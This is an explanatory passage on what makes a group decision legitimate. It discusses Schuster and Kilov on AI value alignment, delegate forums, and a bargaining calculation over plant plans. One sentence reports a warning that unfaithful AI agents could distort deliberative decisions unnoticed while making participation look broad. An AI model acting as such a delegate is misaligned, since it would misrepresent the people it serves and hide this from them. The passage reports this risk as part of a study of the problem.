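A decision is legitimate if the people who have to live with it have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree. This is different from being correct. A forum could secretly poll the best scientists and choose the right plan without giving the town any reason to accept the next one. Or the town could fairly vote for plan D because everyone wrongly believed the plants were harmless.

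In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways to give AI systems acceptable values: collecting moral judgements from the public, training on people's feedback, and training on a written set of principles. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's answers to controversial moral questions. In their view, the methods provide neither a good epistemic reason, meaning evidence that the answers are likely to be right, nor a good political one, such as a fair say in how the system reaches them.

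A forum can do better on the political side if the people affected choose their own delegates and can dismiss them. It has no such advantage on the epistemic side when delegates disagree about values, because nobody can check its record on those questions. A forum can be legitimate without ending in agreement. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists criteria for judging public deliberation, including whether the participants recognise the agreements or disagreements as legitimate.

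The ratings Anthis and colleagues collected are encouraging, but they measure only whether a process seemed fair to its participants. A process can seem fair and still misrepresent people. Low and colleagues warn that unfaithful agents could distort decisions while making participation look broad, and that the people affected might never notice.

A legitimate process can also lead to a worse plan. Suppose new measurements show that the diesel plants are harmless, but the residents still don't want them running, so T's utilities stay the same. The bargain gives the panel plan B, worth 6, although plan D would be worth 8. The panel could take away T's veto or offer the town something in return, such as cheaper electricity. If the offer raised T's value for plan D to 5.6 and left the other delegates' utilities unchanged, D's product would be about 130, just above B's 128. The delegates would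 then prefer D to B, and the town would have agreed to it. If the residents refused every offer, the panel would have to decide whether it had the right to run the plants anyway, which air measurements couldn't settle.
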